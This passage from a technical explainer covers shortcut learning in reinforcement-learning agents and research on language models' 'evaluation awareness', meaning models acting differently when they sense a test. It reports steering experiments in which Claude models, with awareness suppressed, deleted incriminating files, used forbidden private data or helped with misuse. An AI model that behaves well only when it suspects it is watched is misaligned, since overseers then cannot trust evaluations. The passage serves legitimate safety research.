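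To test this explanation, the researchers trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and the training mazes. Some preferred a green line to a red one, and others preferred the red line. This preference, which indicates the grid an agent relies on, explained 56% of the variation in how often the agents chose the yellow gem over the red line. A few agents behaved quite differently. Among 512 agents trained to find a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well.

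In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied how preferences depend on the training goal. They trained 108 agents to reach objects such as a red cross or a black ring, some with one goal and others with two in succession. They then let each agent choose between every pair of 24 objects. The choices were fairly consistent. For each agent, they scored the objects using three quarters of the pairs. In 89.7% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often.

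Shape usually mattered more than colour in these agents, but the result depended on the particular shape. Brown and Young fitted a model in which a table K gives the similarity between features. If g and o list the features of the training goal and another object, and we ignore the model's small starting values, the other object's value as a share of the goal's is

(o·Kg) / (g·Kg).

With the fitted table, an agent trained on a red cross values a blue cross 63% as much as its goal and a red plus sign 29% as much. One trained on a red diamond values a blue diamond 42% as much as its goal and a red plus sign 73% as much. The red-cross agent therefore generalizes mainly by shape, and the red-diamond agent mainly by colour. But the researchers trained only one agent for each sequence of goals, so random seeds could explain some of the differences between agents.

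They also found that agents trained on two goals in succession kept some of their preference for features of the earlier goal. Something similar may have happened to the mouse. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* includes a guess that the mouse first learned to go to the corner and later to seek cheese, and that training stopped before the earlier habit disappeared.

### Language models in grid worlds

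A language model agent can get its goal from written instructions instead of rewards. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to reach a goal square in a grid drawn with text symbols. They compared its moves with the best possible ones and used probes to look for the goal's position in the model's internal states.

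When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. But when the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its inefficient moves were towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key 67.3% of the time. The researchers suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games. The instructions may also have contributed, because they explained how keys open doors and stressed picking up the key first.

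Langosco and colleagues had found a similar attraction to keys in an agent that earned rewards only for opening chests. They trained it in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect keys it couldn't use.

To find out what the language model encoded, Arghal and colleagues trained a probe to predict whether each square was a wall, an open space, the agent or the goal. A nonlinear probe was right for about 70% of squares. It often misplaced the agent and the goal, but by less than two squares on average, even in 15 × 15 grids. They then worked out the best moves on this decoded map to see whether apparent mistakes made sense given what the model had encoded.

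On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the decoded map. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9% were right on the decoded map. The researchers take this as a sign that many errors come from an inaccurate map rather than a failure to pursue the goal. But about 87% of the moves were optimal on the real grid, so the real grid accounts for the model's behaviour better than the decoded map. A wrong move can also be right on an inaccurate map by chance, especially in open grids, where two of the four moves often lead towards the goal.

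The map also became harder to read after the model had written out its reasoning. The probe's accuracy fell from 75% to 60%, while another probe's accuracy at predicting the next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%. The model may have replaced some information about the grid with a decision about what to do next.

Activation patching gave no clear evidence that the model uses the decoded map. The researchers moved the agent or the goal so that a different move became correct, then copied some of the resulting activations into a run on the original grid. The model's move never changed in 456 transplants at a single layer, but it did change when they patched all the layers at once, either at the text symbols for the grid or just before the answer. In a control where both grids had the same correct move, none of 144 transplants changed the model's move, so patching itself didn't disrupt the model.

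The information may be spread over many layers, so replacing it in one layer would leave enough in the others to determine the move. But patching every layer at the grid's symbols is almost the same as giving the model a different grid, so it reveals little about which internal information the model uses. For the mouse, transplanting 11 channels at one layer often changed its choice at the decision square.

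## Pong: an agent that watches the opponent's paddle instead of the ball

Pong is an Atari video game modelled on table tennis. Each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball, and the first to reach 21 points wins. An agent's score is its points minus its opponent's, so it ranges from −21 to 21. In the mazes, researchers could put the cheese far from the corner and see where the mouse went, but for years nobody noticed that Pong also had two cues to separate, the ball and the opponent's paddle.

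The agent's opponent is a simple program that moves its paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below it, so the paddle follows the ball with a small delay. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) let an agent play at random for 100,000 frames and recorded the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle every ten frames. They found a correlation of 99.6% between the two heights.

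With a correlation r of 0.996, predicting the ball's height from the opponent's paddle leaves a typical error of √(1 − r²) = 0.09 times the standard deviation of the ball's height. If the ball is equally likely to be anywhere in the 156 pixels of playing height, that standard deviation is 45 pixels, so the error is roughly 4 pixels. Since the agent's own paddle is 16 pixels tall, an agent that never looked at the ball could keep its paddle in the right place most of the time, at least if the correlation is as high in real rallies as in random play.

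### An agent that decides through named concepts

Delfosse and colleagues discovered the shortcut with a *concept-bottleneck agent*, which has to base its decisions on quantities that people have named in advance. It chooses an action in three steps:

1. It lists the objects on the screen with their properties, such as position and size. In these experiments, the list came directly from the game's memory, so it contained no recognition errors.
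2. It applies fixed formulas to the objects to get relations, such as the vertical distance between two of them.
3. It chooses an action from these numbers.

A small neural network learns the third step by reinforcement learning. The researchers then convert the network into a decision tree, a series of questions such as "is this distance greater than 15 pixels?" that a person can follow. Despite the restriction, the agent scored 17.2 in Pong, compared with 16.4 for an ordinary deep agent that learned from the screen image.

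The researchers followed the tree's decision in one game situation and found that it depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles and very little on the ball. They looked into how the opponent moves only after finding this. They suggest that the agent relied more on the opponent's paddle because the ball sometimes flickers on the screen, which makes it a less reliable cue.

The tree gives better evidence of use than a probe does, because the distance between the paddles is part of the rule that selects the action. But this evidence applies only to this kind of agent. The researchers had to change the game to find out whether ordinary deep agents had learned the same shortcut.

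In the first test, the researchers made the opponent invisible while it kept playing. Both kinds of agent dropped to the level of random play, which scores about −20.7 in the ordinary game. Deep agents trained with a different algorithm, DQN, failed similarly.

### Why importance maps missed it

The deep agents had seemed to play for sensible reasons. The researchers had made *importance maps*, which highlight the parts of an image that affect a network's output. One common way to make such a map is to blur or cover a region i of the image x and measure

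importance of i = |f(x) − f(x with region i covered)|,

where f is the network's output. The maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, as we would expect of an agent that tracks the ball and aims past its opponent.

The maps would look much the same for agents that use the objects differently. One agent might move to the ball's height and use the opponent's paddle to decide where to aim. Another might move to the height of the opponent's paddle and use the ball only to time its shot. Covering the ball or either paddle changes the output of both agents, so both maps highlight all three objects. The maps measure how much each object matters in one frame, not what the agent uses it for. If the opponent disappears, the first agent aims badly but still returns the ball, while the second loses the cue it uses to position its paddle.

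Some maps are made by covering a whole object with the background colour, which is almost the same edit as making the opponent invisible. The invisible-opponent test reveals more because it lasts a whole game and measures whether the agent can still play.

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents' behaviour that used importance maps as evidence. Only three of those claims had additional or more direct experimental evidence.

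Atrey and colleagues also tested a popular claim about Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. Agents often open a tunnel through the wall, and a map highlighted the tunnel, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at it. But when the researchers mirrored the wall, moving the tunnel to the other side, the map no longer highlighted it. They recommend using maps to form hypotheses, then testing these by changing the state of the game, such as where objects are, rather than individual pixels.

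### A visible opponent that stands still

By that standard, hiding the opponent's paddle is a flawed test. The agents had never played without a second paddle on the screen, so they may have failed because the image was unfamiliar, a problem that also affects edited photographs. The concept-bottleneck agent has a similar problem, since its formula for the distance between the paddles presumably still needs some number for the missing paddle.

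*HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024), a collection of modified Atari games, provides a better control. The games' source code isn't public, so HackAtari modifies them by overwriting values in memory as they run. In its version of Pong, the opponent stops after returning the ball and moves again once the agent has hit it back. Both paddles and the ball look normal, and each is in a position it could have in an ordinary game, but the opponent's paddle no longer follows the ball while it approaches the agent.

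Deep agents trained on ordinary Pong with the PPO algorithm scored 16.0 on that game, winning by about 21 points to 5, but −12.6 against the stationary opponent, losing by about 21 to 8. PPO agents trained on the new version scored 18.1, so it isn't too hard to learn. People who had practised on the ordinary game scored −13.7 on it and −12.2 on the new version. The human results are less informative because people already lost the ordinary game so heavily that their scores had little room to fall.

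The agents still scored higher than random play, which scored −20.1. They may have made some use of the ball, but they could also have earned the extra points by following the stationary paddle. The paddle stays at the height where it hit the ball, so an agent that moves to that height will return the ball if it travels nearly level.

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues repeated the test with more agents in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025). The table's last column gives the change in each player's lead over random play, which scored −20.6 in both versions.

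| Player | Ordinary Pong | Stationary opponent | Change in lead over random play |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 | −86% |
| MDQN | 20 | −16 | −89% |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 | −93% |
| C51 | 5 | −13 | −70% |
| PPO | 18 | −15 | −85% |
| PPO, objects masked | 18 | 12 | −16% |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 | −10% |
| People | −15.2 | −12.2 | +55% |

Five of the six ordinary deep agents lost most of their lead. The exception, IMPALA, started out weaker but hardly depended on the opponent's movements. Blüml and colleagues suggest that its network or training procedure could explain this, but they didn't test the two separately. The agent with masked objects used the same algorithm as the ordinary PPO agent, but its input emphasized the game's objects instead of showing the raw image. It kept most of its lead, so the shortcut isn't inevitable even when the training games reward it.

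Neuwirth and Riley (2021) had earlier run into the same problem by accident. In *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models*, they built a version of Pong for an exhibit where visitors could play against an agent. Their agents learned to beat an opponent that always followed the ball, but did no better than random play against a person, or against a program that followed the ball only when it was approaching and otherwise moved at random. Neuwirth and Riley suspected that the agents were using the opponent's paddle to help locate the ball.

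They also tried training an agent against the program that moved at random half the time, but it never scored more than 15 points in a game, even after 10,000 rounds of training. The informative paddle had apparently made the game easier to learn. They guessed that a more visible ball could help in the same way, so they enlarged it from 2 pixels across to at least 6. The resulting agent could compete with a person. This fits the idea that agents rely on the paddle partly because the ball is hard to detect.

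### Removing the opponent from the list

A concept-bottleneck agent is simple to repair. Delfosse and colleagues deleted the opponent from the list of objects and trained an agent on the rest. The repaired agent scored 17.5 in ordinary Pong, about the same as before, and could also play when the opponent was invisible. It won by hitting the ball at steep angles, which made it hard for the opponent to reach.

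An agent therefore doesn't need to observe its opponent to win. The first agent happened to learn to rely on the opponent, though the game didn't require it. The researchers had also removed other concepts, such as colours, so comparing the two scores doesn't isolate the effect of removing the opponent, but a good score without the opponent still shows that the cue is unnecessary.

This result doesn't necessarily carry over to deep agents, which have to find a flickering ball in an image, whereas this agent received the ball's exact position. The better evidence for deep agents is their score of 18.1 after training against the stationary opponent, because they had to return approaching balls without an opponent's paddle that tracked the ball.

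The repair was easy because the opponent had its own entry in the list. Inside a deep network, erasing the paddle's height with LEACE could also remove most of the information about the ball's height, just as erasing the hand removed most of the phone signal.

Delfosse and colleagues also found a fix that leaves the opponent in place. When they gave the agent an extra reward for keeping its paddle level with the ball, it learned to play without relying on the opponent. An untrained agent rarely wins a point, and the extra reward helped with this too. Early in training, winning shots occurred about once every 820 steps instead of once every 2,230. Both this fix and deleting the opponent require the designers to know which cue the agent should use.

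### Other Atari games

Pong could be a special case, since few games contain two objects that move almost in unison. Blüml and colleagues therefore tested agents on 32 variations of 17 Atari games. Most of the variations make a game easier or change only its appearance, because a drop in score on a harder game would be weak evidence of how the agent had been playing.

To check that the variations weren't harder, the researchers analysed results from 128 people recruited online, covering one variation of each of 15 games. Each person practised a game, played it for 15 minutes and then played the variation for another 15. People did better on the variation in 13 of the 15 games, though practice may explain some of the improvement, since everyone played the variation last. The deep agents mostly got much worse. Even IMPALA, the most robust of them, lost more than half of its performance on 10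 of the 15 games. Concept-bottleneck agents were more robust, losing less than 30% on nine games.

Blüml and colleagues conclude that deep agents consistently learn shortcuts. The results show that the agents are brittle, but an agent can fail on an easier game for other reasons. These are some of the average scores:

| Game and change | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, paddle and ball turned red | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
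| Kangaroo, enemies and falling coconuts removed | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Freeway, all cars stopped | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |

In Breakout, the new colours are unfamiliar inputs, as the invisible opponent is in Pong. The agents depend on colour to recognize the paddle and ball, but colour is a property of those objects, not something separate that accompanies them.

In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to climb to a captive baby kangaroo, but punching monkeys earns more points. An agent that has learned to punch monkeys has nothing to do when the monkeys are gone. It pursued the reward it was given, so the reward is at fault. In the *HackAtari* experiments, PPO agents trained directly on the version without enemies also scored 0, so that version gives an agent very little to learn from. The version of Pong with a stationary opponent doesn't have this problem.

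Freeway, in which a chicken crosses a busy road, looks more like Pong, because stopping the traffic removes a pattern that the agents could have relied on. In another version, with all the cars stopped at the edge, PPO's score rose from 31 to 39. PPO can therefore cross without moving traffic, and its trouble in the first version may have come from cars standing in its way. The i-DQN agent's score dropped from 33 to 0 in both versions, which fits a dependence on moving cars much better than PPO's results do.

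## Test scenarios: whether language models act on signs of being evaluated

In ordinary Pong, the ball and the opponent's paddle moved together, so good play didn't show which one an agent followed. Developers' tests of language models pose a similar problem because they tend to look alike. Many use multiple-choice options or tidy, impersonal wording, and many safety tests tell a contrived story in which an AI system has an easy chance to do wrong. A model that recognizes such a test might behave better than it would in ordinary use. Researchers call this recognition *evaluation awareness*. It is *verbalized* if the model writes that it may be in a test, and *unverbalized* if only its internal state carries the information.

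A language model's internal states differ between tests and ordinary use. But the difference may reflect the format that tests share rather than the fact that the model is being tested, and the model may or may not act on it.

### A direction from paired prompts

Researchers usually look for the signal with pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they describe a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used 16 such pairs. In one, for example, the first prompt says that the model is talking to a real user and the second that it is talking to an AI evaluator. At each layer, they averaged the difference between the two states at the last token:

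v = (1/16) Σ [h(real use) − h(test)].

They scaled v to length 1 and scored each new prompt by h·v, so a lower score means a more test-like state.

They then applied the direction to 100 real conversations and 100 questions from MASK, a benchmark for honesty. In all six open models, which had 7 to 49 billion parameters, the direction separated the two sets at the best layer with an AUROC (another name for AUC) above 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing. At several other layers the AUROC was below 0.5, meaning the direction usually scored the benchmark questions as more like real use than the real conversations.

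The prompts in each pair match in topic, length and style, so differences in these can't have directly shaped the direction. But MASK questions differ from real conversations in all three, and the model's representations of "evaluator" and exam-like wording may partly overlap. The direction could therefore separate the questions from the conversations by their formality. Heidari and colleagues checked that random directions don't separate them, but this doesn't rule out formality, because a random direction wouldn't be expected to line up with formality either.

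The base versions of the two Olmo models, which had learned only to continue text, already showed the separation. The first stage of training on conversations strengthened it, and the direction hardly changed afterwards. The base models were presumably distinguishing kinds of text, so format is a serious rival explanation for the separation.

### Exchanging the formats

To separate format from testing, researchers need all four combinations, as with the phone and the hand. Consider a rule that answers "test" whenever a prompt looks like a benchmark question:

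| Prompt | Rule's answer | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Test in benchmark format | Test | Yes |
| Real use in casual format | Real use | Yes |
| Test in casual format | Real use | No |
| Real use in benchmark format | Test | No |

Like the phone-only probe for hands, this rule does well when most prompts have their usual format but does no better than guessing when all four combinations are equally common.

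In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) first asked 37 open models to judge whether conversations came from tests. Twenty-four did better than chance, and the best, Qwen3-14B, reached an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in an earlier study. They then gave 32 models 5,733 prompts that vary format and context independently. The best AUROC fell to 0.622. Gemma-2-9B-Instruct fell from 0.676 to 0.508 and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 0.644 to 0.491, which is no better than guessing. Both models scored above 0.9 on tests in benchmark format but near zero on real-use prompts in the same format, as the rule in the table would.

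That result concerns the models' answers. To study their internal states, Nayan and colleagues used questions from SAD, a benchmark that asks models about their own situation. A direction in those states, derived from paired prompts, separated test-like from deployment-like questions with an AUROC of up to 0.86. The highest score came from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, although models that small could hardly tell tests from real use in their answers. A second kind of probe, trained on SAD questions, reached at least 0.98 on new questions, even after the researchers reworded them. The same rewording cut the accuracy of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct's answers from 57.5% to 33.8%.

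Nayan and colleagues conclude that the internal signal doesn't depend on format and that models encode more than they express. The first conclusion goes beyond what the rewording test shows, because a reworded question keeps its topic and may keep other cues that a probe trained on such questions can use. The second rests on comparing probes on SAD with the models' answers about the conversations, so some of the difference may come from using different materials.

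Earlier work by Viliana Devbunova, who designed the crossed prompts, provides better evidence. According to Nayan and colleagues, she found that probes trained on ordinary benchmarks and chats mostly tracked format, but probes trained on data where format and context varied independently picked up a signal for the context itself. Models therefore seem to encode something about testing, but much less than a high AUROC on ordinary data would suggest.

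### Telling a model that it is in a test

The simplest way to check whether this information affects behaviour is to add it to the prompt. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, did this with a programming task that tempts models to take a forbidden shortcut. Adding a line that said the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut from 34% to 7%. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the share fell only slightly, from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the result very tentative, and it comes from a single environment.

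However, an added sentence can do more than reveal a test. Nayan and colleagues put 200 harmful requests to 35 models with different introductions. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests, 13.2% when the introduction said that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when it said that the situation was real. The two introductions give nearly opposite information about whether this is a test, but both suggest that the answer matters. Fable 5.2 may likewise have responded to a hint that someone was watching rather than to a sign of a test. Adding a line that says the work is real and a colleague will review it would help distinguish the two.

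Framing a request as hypothetical had the opposite effect in a few mid-sized models, raising Qwen2-7B's compliance by 30 points. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, it lowered clear refusals from 16.5% to 10.7% across 2,587 pairs of prompts. Most of the lost refusals became ambiguous answers, and compliance stayed at about 11%.

These experiments show that some models act on information in the prompt about the situation, but not whether they act on the signal that arises when nobody mentions a test.

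### Steering open models

Steering changes the internal signal directly. Nayan and colleagues found that steering three models at a single layer had almost no effect. They then steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at three layers at once, which changed its behaviour on three tasks. Its AUROC for recognizing tests among the conversations fell by up to 0.123. On SAD, it labelled every deployment question as a test. Its rate of compliance with the 200 harmful requests shifted by 7.5 points, upward when they steered toward "test" and downward when they steered toward "real use". Random vectors of matching size had none of these effects.

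The last result is odd because telling models about a grader made them comply less on average, while steering this one toward "test" made it comply more. If the direction encoded that someone is testing the model, steering toward it should have a similar effect to telling the model so. The direction may partly encode that a situation is hypothetical, which also raised compliance in some models. The comparison is loose, since it sets one model against an average of 35, but it shows why researchers need to test whether a direction encodes what its label says.

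Heidari and colleagues measured a different outcome, whether the model writes about being tested. They collected three answers to each of 1,000 MASK questions, and another language model scored each answer from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3. For every model, at least 93.9% of answers scored 0. The probe's output for a question barely predicted these scores, with a rank correlation below 0.19 at every layer.

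That correlation could not have been high. If a yes/no score is positive in a share p of cases, its rank correlation with another measure can be at most √(3p(1−p)). If we treat any score above 0 as a yes, this limit is about 0.41 for the model that mentioned tests most often and 0.07 for the one that mentioned them least. Random directions are a fairer comparison, and in four of the six models the probe's highest correlation was below that of the random directions.

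Steering toward "test" nevertheless raised the average score by about 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in Olmo3-7B and 0.2 in Olmo3-32B. In Qwen3-32B the effect was irregular, and many runs produced empty answers. The strongest settings were drastic, since the added vector was as long as the average state. A vector built from prompts about evaluators may also make words about evaluation more likely without affecting anything else the model does.

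A readable direction doesn't always influence behaviour, even under strong steering along it. *Representation Without Control* (Walsh and Barkett, 2026) studied whether Gemma 3 4B distinguishes gains and losses on paper from realized ones, a difference that affects how people gamble. A direction built from 756 pairs of prompts also separated the two cases on new prompts. If the model used this direction to choose its bets, steering in opposite directions along it should move the bets in opposite directions. But the average bet, on a scale from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs, rose by 12 francs one way and 7 the other, and the median change was zero both times. The direction in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct passed this two-way check on harmful requests.

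### Suppressing the signal in Claude

Anthropic has run the most detailed experiments on whether a model behaves well because of the signal. Its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes steering against 14 directions that might support evaluation awareness, one at a time and at every token. Four directions came from pairs of prompts, such as one describing a simulated test and one describing a conversation. The other ten were sparse autoencoder latents with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". Four of these latents had become more active on safety tests during training.

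The main test consisted of 100 invented scenarios that offer the model a chance to misbehave, for example by deleting evidence against itself.

| Model and intervention | Scenarios with misaligned actions |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, no steering | 0% |
| Sonnet 4.5, random latents suppressed | 0% |
| Sonnet 4.5, most awareness directions suppressed | 0–5% |
| Sonnet 4.5, most effective directions suppressed | 8–9% |
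| Sonnet 4 (an earlier model), no steering | about 11% |

Without steering, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a possible test in more than 80% of its answers. Suppressing any of the 14 directions reduced the rate significantly, and by more than suppressing random latents did. The researchers tried ten random latents and saw no misaligned action, so chance is a poor explanation for misaligned action in eight or nine cases out of 100. The random latents matched the chosen latents in size, but the researchers hadn't standardized the size of the four directions from prompt pairs, so the control is less exact for those four.

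The effect depended heavily on the scenario. Suppression produced misaligned actions in one or a few of 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, and in none of a set about financial crime. An earlier version of the model was more sensitive to suppression, and its rate of misaligned actions on the main test sometimes exceeded Sonnet 4's. Anthropic concludes that Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depends partly on evaluation awareness, but that training also improved its behaviour independently of it.

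Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Opus 4.6 uses better controls, built in the same way as the awareness vectors but from pairs of sentences unrelated to evaluation, such as one about a train arriving at a station and one about it leaving. The researchers suppressed four awareness vectors in automated audits, where another model generates situations and checks for bad behaviour. Only suppressing the vector for testing versus conversation clearly increased misbehaviour, mostly by making Opus 4.6 more likely to help with misuse and to follow harmful instructions from whoever had set it up. The other three vectors and the controls had much smaller effects.

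In tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, misbehaviour stayed near zero whichever vector the researchers suppressed. This is weak evidence that Opus 4.6's behaviour there doesn't depend on awareness of being tested, because the suppression apparently didn't remove that awareness. On the blackmail test, suppression nearly eliminated Opus 4.6's remarks about tests. But when the researchers looked for unverbalized awareness using an activation oracle, a model that describes internal states in words, they still found signs of it in a fairly large share of the transcripts.

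The oracle's figures may be too high, because a single mention of a test at any of 50 sampled tokens was enough to count a transcript as aware. An oracle that wrongly mentioned a test on 2% of tokens, independently, would flag 64% of transcripts with no awareness (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). Even if the figures are too high, a drop in how often the model writes about being tested is a poor measure of how much of the signal remains.

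Newer models carry a stronger signal, but there is less evidence about its effect. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that the internal states of Claude Sonnet 5 largely distinguish tests from real use, with "only modest behavioral effects" so far. The card for Claude Mythos 5.2, from November 2026, includes a score that seems to measure whether the model uses this signal. An investigator with interpretability tools examines each audit transcript, and a judge rates from 1 to 10 how much awareness of a test shaped the model's behavior. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2 transcripts scored 6 or higher, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5.

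A score of 6 means the internal readouts connect awareness to a concrete choice. But the judge only infers this connection, much as researchers once inferred from importance maps that Pong agents followed the ball. cheema objects that the card gives almost no estimate of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. An estimate would require changing the awareness signal and comparing the results.

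### What else the edit may have changed

Suppressing a direction changed Sonnet 4.5's behaviour, and suppressing random directions didn't. This could mean that the model had been using its awareness of the test. The main objection, which Anthropic itself raises, is that a vector may mix awareness with something else that guides behaviour.

Suppose t is a direction for "this is a test" and c is a direction for caution, the two are perpendicular and of length 1, and the model's behaviour depends only on c. If the researchers' vector is (t + c)/√2, subtracting two units of it removes 1.41 units of t and 1.41 units of c. The model then mentions tests less and misbehaves more, but only the loss of c causes the misbehaviour. As with the erasure of the hand from the phone classifier, a random control wouldn't reveal this, because a random direction hardly changes c. The clean control for Sonnet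 4.5 therefore rules out that any change of that size causes misbehaviour, but the researchers' vector could still have caused it by removing caution.

Anthropic considers such a mixture unlikely because the prompt pairs don't mention good or bad behaviour and the latents don't seem to encode ethics. This evidence supports that view, but a prompt can activate caution without mentioning it.

If the vector mixes test recognition with caution, it may still show that the model uses the recognition, depending on how the mixture arose. If recognizing a test makes the model cautious, the model is using the recognition. If odd wording triggers recognition and caution separately, the recognition doesn't cause the caution. Researchers could distinguish these cases by removing the caution component from the vector and steering with the rest at an early layer. If the model still became less cautious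 in later layers, the test signal would be a cause of the caution.

A vector that contains no caution could still represent something broader than testing. A latent for "fake or suspicious content", for example, would also help a model spot real fraud. When the researchers suppressed this latent in Sonnet 4.5, the model knowingly trained a system on private data it had been told not to use. It might do the same in real use if it failed to notice something suspicious, whether or not it had any concept of a test. Anthropic offers a similar reading of the Opus 4.6 results, in which considering whether it is being tested is part of how the model recognizes attempts at misuse. If so, the model would behave no worse in real use than in the tests, because the same suspicion would arise there.

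Steering can also damage a model's reasoning. With one vector suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 deleted incriminating files without the usual deliberation, and Anthropic acknowledges that the intervention may have impaired the model. Steering didn't change Opus 4.6's accuracy on two sets of biology questions, which makes general damage to that model less likely.

Finally, an intervention may activate a pathway that ordinary inputs don't, so it helps to check whether the signal predicts behaviour without one. Anthropic had the earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 answer each of the 100 scenarios ten times. Among the answers that didn't mention a test, the activity of four awareness latents predicted which were misaligned slightly better than chance. This held even when Anthropic measured the latents only on the scenario's text, before the model had written anything. The signal may therefore play some part in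 natural behaviour, but it explains only a small share of the variation, and scenarios that look more like tests may also differ in how tempting they make misbehaviour.

### Splitting a truth probe into latents

Researchers can, in principle, split a direction that mixes several things into parts and test each separately. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) did this in *Decodability is Not Causality* with a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They instructed the model to answer incorrectly and asked it whether statements, such as claims about cities, were true or false. The probe separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98, and deleting its direction flipped 18.1% of the model's answers, so the direction influenced them.

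To find out which parts mattered, they ranked the 16,384 latents of a sparse autoencoder in two ways. The first ranking uses w·dᵢ, which measures how closely latent i's direction dᵢ lines up with the probe's weights w. The second uses the gradient, which measures how fast the model's preference for "True" over "False" changes with the latent's activity. Only two latents were in the top 16 of both rankings.

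They also trained a filter to reproduce the probe's reading from as few latents as possible. This accounts for how active each latent is, since latent i contributes fᵢ(w·dᵢ) to the reading, where fᵢ is its activity. The table shows the effect of removing 16 latents chosen by each method.

| Latents removed | Answers flipped | Relative shift in probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the filter | 17.6% | 0.40 |
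| High on both lists | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Best aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Largest gradient | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Removing the latents best aligned with the probe changed the probe's reading three times as much as removing those high on both lists, but flipped half as many answers. It also took away more of the state, so the size of the edit doesn't explain why fewer answers flipped. Tiwari and colleagues conclude that the geometry of a probe's weights doesn't show which latents the model uses.

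The filter's result limits that conclusion. The filter chose latents using only the probe and their activity, not the model's answers, yet removing them had almost the same effect as deleting the whole direction. A latent with an alignment of 0.5 and an activity of 0.1 adds 0.05 to the probe's reading, while one with an alignment of 0.1 and an activity of 5 adds 0.5. Ranking by alignment puts the first latent ahead, although the second contributes ten times as much to the reading. In Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, the latents that supplied most of the probe's reading also affected the model's answers most.

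It is less clear that the answers changed because the model lost information about truth. In a test on 800 statements, removing the latents high on both lists flipped 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. A general push toward "False" could also cause this pattern. The accuracy figures are a partial check on this. Accuracy fell from 40.3% to 33.0%, so about 74 of the 90 flips turned a correct answer into a wrong one. It follows that the removal flipped at least 22% of the "True" answers to true statements, but at most 4% of the "True" answers to false ones.

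We would expect this pattern if the latents carried evidence that a statement is true. But the model had been told to answer incorrectly, so its "True" answers to true statements may have been its least certain, and a uniform push toward "False" would flip those first. Comparing statements on which the model was initially equally certain would distinguish the two explanations.

The same method could help with the vectors in Claude. Researchers could split the vector for testing versus conversation into latents, remove the caution latents and the testing latents separately, and compare the effects. The results would be harder to interpret than in the truth experiment, where the model's answer almost directly reports the concept. There are many steps between recognizing a test and deciding whether to delete a file, and other concepts can influence each step.

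## Planted hidden pathways: when an intervention gives the wrong answer

Changing part of a model's internal state gives better evidence that the model uses a concept than reading that state with a probe, but it can also mislead. A patch can make an unused concept look used by producing an effect that the network never produces on real inputs. An ablation can miss a concept the network does use when other parts of the network compensate for the loss.

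### Activating a silent component

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how a patch can create its own effect. Their example is a tiny network that turns a number x into the hidden state (x, 0, x) and then computes

output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x.

The third component carries x to the output. The first also equals x, but it does not affect the output. The second could change the output, but it is zero for every input.

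To patch along a direction v of length 1, a researcher replaces only the state's component in that direction:

h_patched = h + ((h_source − h)·v)v.

The table shows what happens when the target input is 1 and the source input is 5.

| What is copied from the source | State afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First component | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second component | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
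| Third component | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| Whole state | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |

Copying the first or second component alone doesn't change the output, but copying along the direction that combines them changes it as much as copying the third does. The two inputs differ along this direction only because their first components differ. Copying along it spreads that difference over both components, which raises the second from 0 to 2 and adds 4 to the output.

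The same thing could happen in the invented phone classifier. Suppose its state has a third entry d that is zero for every real picture, and that

score = 3p + 0q + 6d.

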